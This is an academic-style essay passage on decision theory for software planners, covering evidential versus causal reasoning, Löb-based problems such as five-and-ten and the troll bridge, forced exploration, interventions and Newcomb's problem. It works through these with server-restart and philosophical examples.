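The tickle defence works best when the planner knows everything that determines its choice, but such a planner may be able to work out what it will choose. Suppose it concludes that it will restart the server. Leaving the server alone then has probability zero, so

P(outage given left alone) = P(outage and left alone) ÷ P(left alone) = 0 ÷ 0

The planner has no score for one of the two options it is comparing. A causal model avoids this problem because it deletes the term for the action instead of dividing by it.

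If the planner is slightly uncertain about its choice, it can divide by the probability of each action, but the result may be a bad answer. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take its best action only if cosmic rays damage its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, the agent should believe that it is damaged and that it would pay a large sum for a reset, so the best action may look worse than the alternative.

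Suppose a planner almost always leaves servers alone. It restarts one only when a memory error flips its output, which happens once in a million decisions. The error corrupts other commands too, so 90% of those restarts end in an outage. With the same utilities as before, the evidential score is −95 for restarting and −20 for leaving the server alone. The planner leaves the server alone, so nearly all its restarts continue to come from memory errors. Its conditional probability of an outage given a restart is accurate, but the planner can't use it to predict what a deliberate restart would do.

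### The five-and-ten problem

Planners that use logical proof instead of probabilities can also go wrong this way. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the difficulties of agents that are part of the world they reason about. In one of their examples, an agent that knows its own code and cares only about money chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note.

The agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the agent searches for long enough, it will take the 5, even though this procedure looks safe.

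The proof uses Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Here, P is "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will eventually find the proof and take the 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. It will then get 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It will not take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because a material conditional is true whenever its if-clause is false.
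4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's system can follow this reasoning and prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The agent ruled out one of its options and then ranked them by material conditionals. Bonanno's theory forbids this by requiring that every available action remain possible. Thinking longer doesn't help, since the proof is valid and the agent's choice makes P true.

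Demski and Garrabrant admit that this agent is rigged, because it takes the 5 when it finds a suitable proof and the 10 by default. A fairer agent would accept any proof about the payoffs and take the better option. If it looked for short proofs first, it would take the 10, since the true payoffs are easy to prove. But if a more complicated program produced the same payoffs, the misleading proof could be the shorter one. Adding uncertainty about the situation doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still make the same mistake when it reasons about the case where it does.

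A false if-clause can also make an option look too good. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "low", where "high" yields 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. One can prove that the program won't output "medium", and therefore that if it does, it will get 3. A method that looks for the policy with the best provable outcome may then recommend "medium".

### The troll bridge

This error suggests a safeguard. If an agent could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best possible outcome, so it would take that action. A consistent agent that works this way can therefore never prove that it won't take an action. Other agents can use an explicit "chicken rule", under which they immediately take any action they prove they won't take.

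Demski's forum post *Troll Bridge* presents a case, due to Sam Eisenstat, where this safeguard leads to a new error. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay where it is for 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the bad reason is that the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent takes whichever action has the best payoff it can prove. It reasons as follows:

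1. Suppose that I cross, and that I can prove that crossing gives −10.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing gives 10 or 0. I would then have proved two different payoffs for the same action, so my logic would be inconsistent.
3. The troll blows up the bridge if my logic is inconsistent, so crossing would give −10.
4. Therefore, if I can prove that crossing gives −10, crossing does give −10.
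5. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing gives −10.

The agent can also prove that staying gives 0, so it stays. Its caution is understandable, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. But its certainty that the bridge would explode is strange, because it should be unsure.

In the probabilistic version, the agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, which is its chicken rule, and otherwise maximises expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. An agent that was 99% sure of its logic should value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But a similar proof makes the agent certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it would refuse to cross even if an explosion reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

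Demski compares this to a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. An internal defect would make the agent more likely to act and would also cause harm, so the agent treats the action as a sign of the defect. The proof-based agent and the evidential agent both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know, as if they had observed it.

A commenter thought the agent's reasoning could be sane, because if it crosses, it must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied that a chess player can't call a move insane until they have worked out where it leads without assuming that they are insane. Otherwise, they might avoid a good move just because it would be out of character.

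Few practical planners prove theorems about their own code. Demski says that a typical reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards by trial and error, can cross without trouble if it starts out optimistic. The memory-error example may matter more in practice because it requires no theorems, only a planner that estimates what follows its own rare actions.

### Forced exploration and counterfactuals

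One remedy is to make the planner take every action occasionally. If it restarts a random 1% of servers, these restarts far outnumber the one-in-a-million errors, and P(outage given restart) falls from 90% to just over 12%, close to the interventional figure.

A commenter on Christiano's post proposed adding random noise to the planner's actions and letting the noise shrink to zero. This keeps every conditional probability defined, but the answer depends on the kind of noise. Noise from coin tosses gives 12%, however rare the tosses become, while noise from memory errors gives 90%.

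Demski and Garrabrant add that the planner must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it can, it may treat exploration as a separate situation and learn nothing from it about ordinary decisions. They suggest having the planner take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

Even unpredictable exploration can give the wrong answer if others respond to the planner's usual behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. An occasional random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't predict it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. An applicant that learned from this to steal regularly would not get the job.

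In the troll's case, crossing at random counts as crossing for a bad reason, so the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent explores. Demski also says, without giving the proof, that one kind of learning agent could cross safely many times, then find the argument from Löb's theorem and stop crossing.

The other remedy is a counterfactual that stays meaningful when the planner knows it won't take the action. An intervention in a causal graph is one such counterfactual, but Soares and Fallenstein object that nobody has specified how to draw the graph. The graph has to represent the planner's action as a single variable, even though the action comes from many transistors. If one option takes so much computation that the machine overheats, a graph that leaves out the transistors may not capture that effect.

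They would prefer to ask what would follow if the planner's algorithm had a different output. For a deterministic algorithm, this supposition contradicts mathematics, and in 2014 they had no satisfactory account of which other mathematical facts should change with it. Demski and Garrabrant still listed this as an open problem in 2019. Demski notes that Eisenstat's example was originally an objection to a proposed account that ranked suppositions by proof length.

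### Can a planner predict its own choice while deliberating?

Some philosophers would avoid these problems by denying that a deliberating agent can have probabilities for its own actions. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended this view, often summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". One argument for it is that a probability is supposed to guide the odds at which someone would bet. A person who can decide whether to raise their hand can win any bet on it by choosing accordingly, so the odds no longer measure a belief. Bonanno's worry about people who treat their own leanings as evidence and keep changing their minds also supports this view.

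James Joyce and Alan Hájek are among those who disagree. A bet can give someone a new reason to act, which makes betting a poor way to measure this kind of belief but doesn't show that people lack such beliefs. People often know what they will do and can still say what would happen if they did something else, as in Torre's boulder example. Huttegger has to assume that choosers can have such probabilities, because he models deliberation as changes in them.

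Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, takes the middle position that a planner need not assign a probability to its own choice, but its other beliefs must be compatible with some such probability. Suppose a student thinks she has a 20% chance of passing if she studies, 20% if she doesn't, and 90% overall. These beliefs are irrational even if she assigns no probability to studying, because no such probability would make the three figures consistent.

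For software, the dispute is partly about design, because an engineer can withhold a program's predictions of its own output from the part that compares actions. An evidential planner built this way can't calculate its conditional probabilities by dividing by P(A), so it needs another source for them. It also can't use the full self-knowledge that makes the tickle defence strongest. But a planner that can read its own code may still work out its choice, as the five-and-ten agent does.

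### When the best action makes no difference

Vassend uses this middle position to argue that evidential decision theory can't handle some ordinary decisions, with no predictor or hidden common cause. Your computer freezes about once every three weeks, so you think it has a two-thirds chance of getting through the next week. There is no repair shop nearby and you know nothing about computers. It seems best to leave it alone, for two reasons:

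- Leaving it alone won't change its chance of working.
- Trying to repair it will lower that chance.

If influence is a change in conditional probability, the first claim means that P(works given left alone) = P(works), and the second means that P(works given repair attempt) is less than P(works). But P(works) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely you are to do each. Suppose the computer has a two-thirds chance of working if you leave it alone and a one-third chance if you try to repair it, and you are 25% likely to try. Then P(works) is 58%, and leaving the computer alone appears to raise its chance of working from 58% to 67%. Vassend concludes that an evidentialist can't accept both claims.

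A causal model avoids this difficulty. In Vassend's formal example, a system works well when one part matches another, as it usually does if nobody interferes. Forcing the first part into a fixed position breaks the link between them, while doing nothing leaves the original probabilities unchanged. Similarly, overriding the server operators and restarting every server, or none, would score worse than letting them follow the alarm.

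However, Vassend's proof has a gap. It multiplies the second claim by the probability of a repair attempt, and the inequality stays strict only if this probability is above zero. If you are certain to leave the computer alone, P(works) and P(works given left alone) are both two-thirds, and P(works given repair attempt) can still be one-third, so both claims are true. This requires a conditional probability for an action with probability zero, which Vassend allows by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. An evidentialist can therefore accept both claims once the decision is certain, but not while there is still some chance of a repair attempt.

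An undecided evidentialist also doesn't need both claims to make the right choice. It is enough that the computer is more likely to work if left alone than after an attempted repair. Vassend replies that if you give up the first claim, you can no longer set P(works) to the two-thirds in your records. But those records describe a computer that nobody was trying to repair, so the evidentialist can still use them to estimate P(works given left alone). Similarly, the log's overall outage rate of 12.8% is the rate given that the planner leaves the operators to their work.

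Vassend also argues that evidentialists can't choose whatever conditional probabilities give the right answer, because they could then copy the causal probabilities and the two theories would no longer differ. This is a fair objection to a proposal like Dohrn's in *Egan and Agents*, which tests for cases where evidential decision theory would mislead the chooser and then stipulates that the relevant conditional probabilities are equal. The objection is weaker against someone who matches each record to the conditions that produced it. But an undecided evidential planner still has no forecast for the computer that is separate from its forecast of its own behaviour, whereas a causal planner can start from how the system runs without intervention and ask whether any intervention would improve it.

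## Should the planner treat its own act as an intervention?

When an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which servers to restart, the restarts no longer depend on their usual causes. A planner's choice, however, depends on its program, its inputs and the machine it runs on. If the planner scores a restart by P(outage | do(restart)), it treats its decision as though it came from outside the system, which requires some justification.

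### One rule, two events

*Conditioning and Intervening* (Meek and Glymour, 1994) argues that much of the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists is misplaced. Both sides can weight outcomes by ordinary conditional probabilities and choose the action with the best average, but an evidential theorist conditions on the action, while a causal theorist conditions on an intervention that brings the action about.

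For the servers, this means adding a variable to the causal graph. Suppose a senior engineer can override the operators by forcing or preventing a restart, but usually lets them follow the alarm. The earlier graph gains one arrow, from the override to the restart, and nothing in the graph causes the override.

The argument relies on the causal Markov condition, under which each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. The override has no causes in the graph, so it is independent of everything except the restart and its effects. Conditioning on a forced restart therefore gives the interventional probability of an outage, 12%, and conditioning on a restart by the operators gives the evidential one, 29.2%, so both figures are ordinary conditional probabilities.

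The choice of event also decides Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time, and let p be the probability, before any choice, that the opaque box holds the million. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, works out the expected winnings:

| Condition on | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The act | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| An intervention | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

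Taking one box is better by $899,000 on the first line, and taking both is better by $1,000 on the second, whatever p is. Meek and Glymour held that the line a chooser should use depends on whether the decision really is an intervention, which is a question about causes and not about rationality. Pearl, by contrast, thinks choosers should always regard themselves as intervening.

### Crystal balls and time machines

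Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extended the proposal to agents with foreknowledge from crystal balls or time travel. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, counts a belief about the future as foreknowledge only if the future events themselves cause it, so a confident forecast, such as that it will snow in Toronto next winter, doesn't count.

Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* illustrates Hitchcock's method with someone who would enjoy smoking but fears lung cancer. In the example, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle has revealed that this person's lungs will blacken. Hitchcock first switches to the probabilities that hold when the person intervenes on smoking, and then conditions on the oracle's report. The chance of cancer is then the same with or without smoking, so the person may as well smoke. If the steps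 were reversed, the report would describe only what happens without an intervention, and abstaining might still keep the lungs from blackening.

Older causal theories differ on such cases. Under Sobel's version, the agent should not smoke, because smoking would still raise the chance of cancer, while under Lewis's the agent may smoke.

Hitchcock also discusses a time-travel case from Egan. A woman can send fire engines back to the Library of Alexandria or go back herself and steal one book before the fire. She knows from historical records that the library burned. In Hitchcock's graph, the outcome variable can be no books saved, one saved, or all saved. The records rule out only the last, so sending the fire engines is pointless but stealing a book is still worth trying, as Egan recommends.

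### When a known effect turns the choice into evidence

Hitchcock's method can go wrong when the known effect has a second cause that the chooser cares about. Stern explains why with an example in which Fiona eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers and has food poisoning the next day. If she learns that lunch was fine, she should suspect dinner, although neither restaurant affects the other. Her illness is a collider, a variable at which two arrows on a path meet. Learning the value of a collider, or of one of its effects, makes two independent causes of the collider evidence about each other.

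The same thing can happen to an intervention. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern imagines a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies are more likely to survive if their mothers smoked, because low weight caused by smoking is less dangerous than low weight caused by a certain genetic condition. The woman would find smoking a bit unpleasant. Should she start smoking?

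For example, suppose that 40 in 1,000 babies have the condition and that all 40 are underweight. Of the other 960, 240 would be underweight if their mothers smoked and 48 if they didn't. Given that her baby will be underweight, the probability of the condition is 40 in 280 (14%) if she intervenes to smoke, and 40 in 88 (45%) if she intervenes to abstain. She has conditioned on an intervention, as a causal theorist is supposed to, and smoking still seems to be evidence that her baby doesn't have the genetic condition.

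A planner that knows an outage is coming would have the same problem. Given the outage, the probability of a fault is 67% if the planner forces a restart (80 of 120 outages) and 80% if it prevents a restart (160 of 200). If faulty servers are expensive to replace, the planner seems to have a reason to restart the server, even though a restart repairs nothing.

This can happen without an oracle. Stern describes a smoker whose lungs are already black and who consults a published model whose only lung variable is for their later state. The smoker has to enter a fact about the present as though it were a result of the choice. A planner could do the same if it sees that a disk has already failed but its model only has a variable for disk failure after a restart.

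Stern proposes conditioning on an intervention that brings about the known effect, instead of on the effect itself. The pregnant woman would reason as though something unconnected with either smoking or genes had fixed the baby's weight. The probability of the condition is then 4% whatever she does. This method suits the case of the failed disk, since the restart could not have caused an earlier failure. It is harder to defend for the pregnant woman, because for all she knows, her smoking will be the cause of the baby's low weight. Stern admits that the method departs from the usual Bayesian practice of conditioning on exactly what one has learned, and that this may be the start of a new argument against causal decision theory.

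Some people may not want the solution. In an example that Stern credits to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door if necessary. Your crystal ball shows your door broken tomorrow morning. The chance of a burglary is only 1 in 1,000 if you kick the door in yourself, but high if you don't. A causal theorist should tell you not to kick it, since doing so has no influence on the burglar's choice, but Stern isn't sure this is the right advice.

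### Two meteorologists

Meek and Glymour's proposal has a second problem, which arises even when the planner knows nothing about the future. The causal Markov condition is plausible for objective probabilities, such as the frequencies that a mechanism produces. But a planner has to use its own degrees of belief, and variables can be correlated under these even when they aren't under the objective probabilities.

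Stern's example has two meteorologists, one of whom is right. The pessimist gives rain in New Orleans a chance of 0.8 and bad air in Shanghai a chance of 0.8. The optimist gives each a chance of 0.4. Both treat the two events as independent, and you have no idea which of them to trust, so your probability of bad air is 0.6. Then you look out of your window in New Orleans and see rain. The pessimist thought rain twice as likely as the optimist did, so your confidence in the pessimist should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Your probability of bad air in Shanghai becomes

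2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.67 (approximately)

although the weather in one city has no influence on the air in the other.

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz gives an example about smoking. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, and you are evenly divided between two hypotheses. On the first, you have a 90% chance of intervening to smoke and a 90% chance of cancer. On the second, both chances are 10%. Each hypothesis treats the intervention and the cancer as independent. But intervening to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis, so your probability of cancer is 82% if you do and 18% if you don't. A planner that conditions on interventions will therefore avoid smoking because of a correlation it doesn't believe is causal.

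Something similar can happen in a randomised trial. Suppose engineers restart 90% of servers at a site with many outages and 10% at a site with few, using a lottery at each. If an analyst pools the two sites, restarts will look harmful. The remedy is to compare servers within each site and then average, which is in effect what Stern's interventionist decision theory does with causal hypotheses:

U(A) = the sum, over all hypotheses K, of P(K) × the expected utility of intervening to do A if K is true

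Each K consists of a causal graph and its objective probabilities. In Schwarz's example, the probability of cancer is now ½ × 90% + ½ × 10%, or 50%, for both options. The planner weights each hypothesis by its present confidence in it, so its choice can't count as evidence for any hypothesis. But this is no longer the rule that Meek and Glymour thought both camps could share.

Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu (2019), in *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences*, suggest a different solution that uses imprecise probabilities. As Stern reads the proposal, you would keep both meteorologists' forecasts as a set instead of averaging them. Bad air then has a probability of 0.8 or 0.4 both before and after the rain, and no correlation appears.

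Stern objects that averaging is often reasonable. For example, someone evenly divided between thinking a coin is fair and thinking it is two-headed may reasonably give heads a probability of 75%. Most defenders of imprecise probabilities agree, and Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu leave open what to do when someone has definite confidence in each candidate. Some defenders, including Levi, also require the set to contain every average of its members, which would bring the correlation back. Another difficulty is that independence can mean several things when probabilities are imprecise. *Imprecise Bayesian networks as causal models* finds that none of these meanings gives a compelling basis for a causal reading.

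A planner that refuses to average over candidate graphs also has a practical problem. In the earlier server log example, restarting is the better option on one graph and the worse option on the other, so the planner has no overall ranking and needs a further rule to choose.

### What counts as a genuine choice

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to rescue the shared rule by restricting the choices it covers. The correlation in Schwarz's example arises because the hypotheses disagree about how likely you are to smoke. If both gave it the same chance, smoking would be no evidence for either, and your probability of cancer would stay at 50%. Stern proves this in general. If every hypothesis gives the choice X the same probability c and treats X as independent of Y, then averaging over the hypotheses gives

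P(X and Y) = c × P(Y)

so X and Y remain independent in the chooser's own beliefs.

Stern considers two conditions that would guarantee this:

- **Chance Transparency:** a choice is genuine only if the chooser is certain of the chance of each option.
- **Chance Indifference:** a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance, which is 50% when there are two.

Chance Indifference is based on the thought that if the existing chances pushed you towards an option, the choice wouldn't be fully yours. Transparency is weaker, and draws on the idea that people know their own intentions without having to observe themselves.

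Only Chance Indifference helps the pregnant woman. With the earlier figures, she starts with a 50% chance of intervening to smoke, and the oracle's report raises that chance to 280 in 368, or 76%. Her options no longer have equal chances, so she isn't making a genuine choice if the baby's weight depends on what she decides. Stern thinks she should therefore deliberate as though something else had fixed the weight.

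This is hard to believe as an account of human choice, since people usually come to a decision with habits and inclinations. Stern concedes that it may be naive and does not insist that it is true. Stern also suggests that if it is false, that may be an argument against causal decision theory.

Software doesn't meet the conditions any better. Given its code and inputs, a deterministic planner has a 0% or 100% chance of restarting a server. Stern's chances are relative to a causal model, so a model that leaves out the code could still give each option a 50% chance, but nothing ensures that it will. Transparency is easier to achieve, because an engineer can make a planner restart servers at random at a known rate. Randomizing works for trials, but a planner that has worked out which action is best has no reason to choose at random.

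### A planner that is unsure whether it is intervening

The view in Stern's thesis is more permissive: people can have real decisions to make even when they aren't intervening. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The errors then have nothing to do with the chooser, so she can't cause one, and Stern thinks she should take one box. If she doesn't know why the predictor errs, she should be unsure whether she is intervening.

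An obvious approach is to average the two lines of the Newcomb table, weighted by the chooser's confidence that she is intervening. At 50% confidence, taking one box is worth p × $500,000 + $475,000, and taking both is worth p × $500,000 + $26,000. She should take both only if she is more than 899/900 (about 99.9%) sure that she is intervening.

Stern rejects this average because a choice can be independent of one cause of an action and not of another. In Stern's example, Moriah is thinking of colouring her skin yellow for a zombie costume. Yellowish skin can come from an iron deficiency, which also causes fatigue, or from a weird obsession with Halloween, which also gets children ostracised at school. Moriah knows that her intention has nothing to do with her iron level, but it might come from an obsession she hasn't noticed. The average would make her worry about fatigue as well as ostracism,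 because it treats every failure to intervene alike.

Stern's preferred rule, which also appears in *Decision and Intervention* (Stern 2019), adds the intention to the graph as a separate variable. Each hypothesis specifies what, if anything, influences the intention. The chooser calculates the expected utility of forming the intention under each hypothesis, then averages the results, weighting each by her current confidence in that hypothesis. None of Moriah's hypotheses has an arrow from iron deficiency to her intention, so fatigue does not affect which option the rule favors.

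For a planner, the intention is its command. Suppose the planner suspects it has the problem described earlier, in which a fault in its server distorts its calculations. If it does have this problem, the evidential figures apply to its command; otherwise, the interventional ones do. With the usual utilities, Stern's rule favours a restart only if the planner is less than about 10% confident that its calculations are distorted.

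A causal theorist will object that a restart halves the outage rate of a faulty server whether or not the planner's calculations are distorted, and that leaving the server alone only spares the planner some bad news. Stern accepts a similar result in the imagined case of a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, where someone who suspects that the gene is influencing their intention should count the correlation against smoking. Nearly all philosophers who discuss the case think the correlation should be irrelevant, including many evidentialists, who argue that self-knowledge screens off the gene. Stern's rule does give the popular answer in Egan's case of the button that kills all psychopaths, where most people think you shouldn't press it.

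### A robot with no outside cause

Schwarz's other objections concern whether suitable interventions exist. In a causal graph, an intervention needs a cause of the action that is independent of the action's other causes. Suppose a robot faces Newcomb's problem, its program fully determines its choice, and the predictor errs only because its view of the program is imperfect. Nothing outside the program can change the robot's choice, so Meek and Glymour's causal theorist has no intervention to condition on, but the robot still has to choose. Schwarz points out that many people study decision theory in order to program such machines, so the theory shouldn't require a kind of freedom that almost nobody thinks robots have.

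Stern's thesis quotes Dummett's argument that the thought "the psychologist already knows which I shall do" may fill a chooser with despair but does not excuse them from deciding. Likewise, as long as the robot doesn't know what it will do, and will do whatever it decides, it has possibilities to rule out. This is a better response than saying that the robot isn't making a genuine choice and that norms of rational choice don't apply to it, which doesn't help an engineer who has to write the program.

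Adding some randomness to the robot doesn't answer the objection. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in a person's muscles sometimes cause them to take one box. The fluctuations are independent of the person's character, so they count as interventions in the technical sense. But conditioning on them would be the wrong way to assess taking one box, because the person doesn't control them and they don't respond to what the person believes or wants. Similarly, if a random surge in a robot's motors makes its gripper snap shut on a cup, the result may be poor evidence of what would happen if the robot decided to pick the cup up.

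Schwarz concludes that decision theory can do without interventions. A planner can instead divide the possibilities by facts that its action can't affect, and condition on the ordinary action within each. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is either full or empty, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in each case, so it is better overall. In the server example, the planner separates faulty servers from sound ones. This gives the adjustment formula again, which includes no outside cause of the restart.

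The method needs a division fine enough to capture everything that links the action to the outcome, apart from the action's own effects. Lewis, whose theory Schwarz is reviving, used hypotheses that specify how everything the chooser cares about depends on their actions. Stern, following James Joyce, objects that nobody can hold anything so detailed in mind, whereas a causal graph can leave out whatever isn't a common cause of two of its variables. The problem of actions with probability zero also returns if the robot is deterministic. If its program never restarts sound servers, then P(outage given restart, sound) is zero divided by zero, and the robot needs a causal model or some other source for the figure.

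### Intervention as a way of calculating

The simplest reply to Schwarz is that an intervention can be a change to the planner's model rather than an event in the world. A planner can replace the restart's equation in its model even if nothing in the world could force a restart, and without claiming anything about how its own choice comes about. A deterministic robot can run the calculation once for each option and take the better one without considering motor disturbances.

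Several authors treat the do-operator as one way of supposing something. *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles* (Blackwell 2023) describes it as arguably the easiest to understand of the kinds of supposing that lead to causal decision theory. *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter 2026) derives both indicative and subjunctive supposing from transformations of a single causal model.

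However, this reply gives up Meek and Glymour's attempt to reconcile the two camps by having both condition on real events and disagree only about which event occurs. If nobody believes that an intervention will occur, its probability is zero, and the planner is no longer asking what is likely given something it will actually do. Stern raises this objection to Pearl's do-operator and to Meek and Glymour's own version, which treats interventions as merely hypothetical. Huber showed that the interventional probability is still a conditional probability in a broader distribution, but that distribution differs from the planner's actual beliefs, so the two camps still disagree about how a chooser should suppose an action.

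That loss matters less for a planner than for a peacemaker. The calculation gives the right figures for the servers, and it avoids the correlation in Schwarz's smoking example if the planner does it separately for each causal hypothesis and averages the results. The designer still has to decide which equation to replace. It could be the one for a single command or the one for the rule that produces all the planner's commands, and these choices can give different answers if a predictor or another copy of the planner depends on the same rule.

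## What should the planner hold fixed when others predict or copy it?

When a planner sends commands to a server, its model can replace either a single command or the rule behind it with the same result, because nothing else depends on how the planner decides. People rarely meet accurate predictors or copies of themselves, but in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) expect AI systems to meet both often, because others can inspect and duplicate their source code or weights.

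### Newcomb's problem in numbers

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the planner to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whether the planner takes only the opaque box or both boxes, and the planner knows this but not the prediction.

The evidential scores are then:

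one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

On the interventional reading, the predictor's accuracy makes no difference. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever probability q the planner assigns to the opaque box being full.

So an evidential planner takes one box and a causal planner takes both, even if the predictor isn't very accurate. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates that the evidential rule favours taking one box when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

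Copies raise the same problem without a predictor. Suppose two machines run the same program on the same inputs. Each can take $1,000 or decline it, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other declines. Each machine does better by taking the $1,000, whatever the other does, but both do better if both decline than if both take it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction.

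If the copies always match, the evidential scores are $1,000,000 for declining the money and $1,000 for taking it. If hardware errors make the copies differ in 1% of cases, the scores are $990,000 and $11,000. On the interventional reading, taking the money is worth $1,000 more than declining it in either case, because neither machine affects the other.

### The case for each choice

The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so leaving the clear box behind can only cost the planner $1,000. A friend who had looked inside the opaque box would want the planner to take both, whatever the friend had seen.

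Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, also diagnoses a problem with the evidential calculation, which scores each action as though the planner were certain to take it. In Newcomb's problem, this means scoring one-boxing as though the opaque box is probably full and two-boxing as though it is probably empty, even though it is the same box and the planner has only one opinion about what is in it.

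One-boxers reply that, over many rounds, planners that take one box average $990,000, while planners that take both average $11,000. The causal theorist answers that the two groups were offered different amounts. Among planners that faced a full box, those that took both left with more, and the same is true for an empty box.

This answer is correct about the boxes, but the planner faced an empty box because of its own design. A causal planner that could bind itself before the predictor examined it would commit to taking one box, since the commitment would cause the predictor to fill that box. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a planner that takes the action it would have wanted to commit to gets the same money without needing a way to commit. The causal theorist has to say that making the commitment was wise but that keeping it, once the box is full, is a mistake that costs $1,000.

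Neal thinks the debate over Newcomb's problem has lasted 57 years because philosophers have left the predictor's method vague. A realistic predictor might sort people into categories and predict that each person will choose what most people in their category choose. Neal discusses a game-show story in which the host's oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. She then learns nothing new from her choice, so this isn't Newcomb's problem.

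If the student had just joined the department and didn't know what her fellow students thought, her choice could be evidence of what they would do, and therefore of the prediction. Neal argues that she should still take both boxes, because the oracle based its prediction on what other students do, and she can't change that by leaving the $1,000 behind.

Neal argues that near-perfect prediction is different because it would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. If an accurate simulation of a conscious mind is itself conscious, a chooser can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulation. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill that box, so even causal decision theory can recommend taking only one. Suppose the planner gives itself a probability s of being the simulation and cares only about the real participant's winnings. Compared with taking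 both boxes, taking one gains $1,000,000 with probability s and loses $1,000 otherwise, so it is better if s is more than about 0.1%.

Neal's standard problem has human participants, who can't feasibly be simulated in this way. Simulating software may only require running the program. But someone who can read the program may be able to prove what it will do without running it. In that case, there would be no simulated planner that the real one could mistake itself for, so the causal planner would take both boxes again.

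### When a leaning changes the scores

A causal planner's leaning affects its estimate of q. If it finds itself inclined to take both boxes, it should expect the opaque box to be empty. This does not change its choice in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more at every value of q.

It does matter in Death in Damascus, the problem that Khan used to test Huttegger's reconciliation. Suppose that Death predicts the planner's city with 99% accuracy, that survival is worth 1 and death 0, and that the planner gives itself a probability p of going to Aleppo. Death is then in Aleppo with probability

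0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p

The planner survives if it goes where Death isn't, so the causal values are

Aleppo: 1 − (0.01 + 0.98p) = 0.99 − 0.98p

Damascus: 0.01 + 0.98p

At p = 0.2, Aleppo scores about 0.79 and Damascus 0.21, so the planner should lean more towards Aleppo. At p = 0.8 the scores are reversed. They are equal only at p = 0.5, where each is 0.5. The more confident the planner becomes that it will take an action, the worse that action looks. Philosophers call this decision instability.

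### Egan's cases and Joyce's reply

Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, used unstable cases to argue that the causal rule gives bad advice. Joyce assigned numbers to Egan's case of a would-be assassin who may have a brain lesion. Of the people in her position, 20% have the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Hitting is worth 10, missing −30 and not shooting 0.

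Before she deliberates, her probability of having the lesion is 20%, so the causal value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, which is more than 0. But 16 of every 24 people who shoot have the lesion, so the expected result given that she shoots is 2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10, or about −16.7. Egan concludes that, under causal decision theory, she should shoot even though she can expect shooting to make things worse. He thought evidential decision theory was wrong too, and had no third theory to offer.

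Joyce denies that the causal rule tells the would-be assassin to shoot. In his view, she should act on her scores only once they reflect everything she can learn, without giving anything up, about what her actions would cause, including what she can learn from the scores themselves. Similarly, a blackjack player who is free to look at her face-down card should look before asking for another. When the would-be assassin notices that shooting scores 2, she should become more confident that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion.

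Joyce uses Skyrms's feedback model of deliberation to follow this process to its end. In each round, the agent raises the probability of any action that scores above the current average, adjusts her beliefs about the lesion to match, and scores the actions again.

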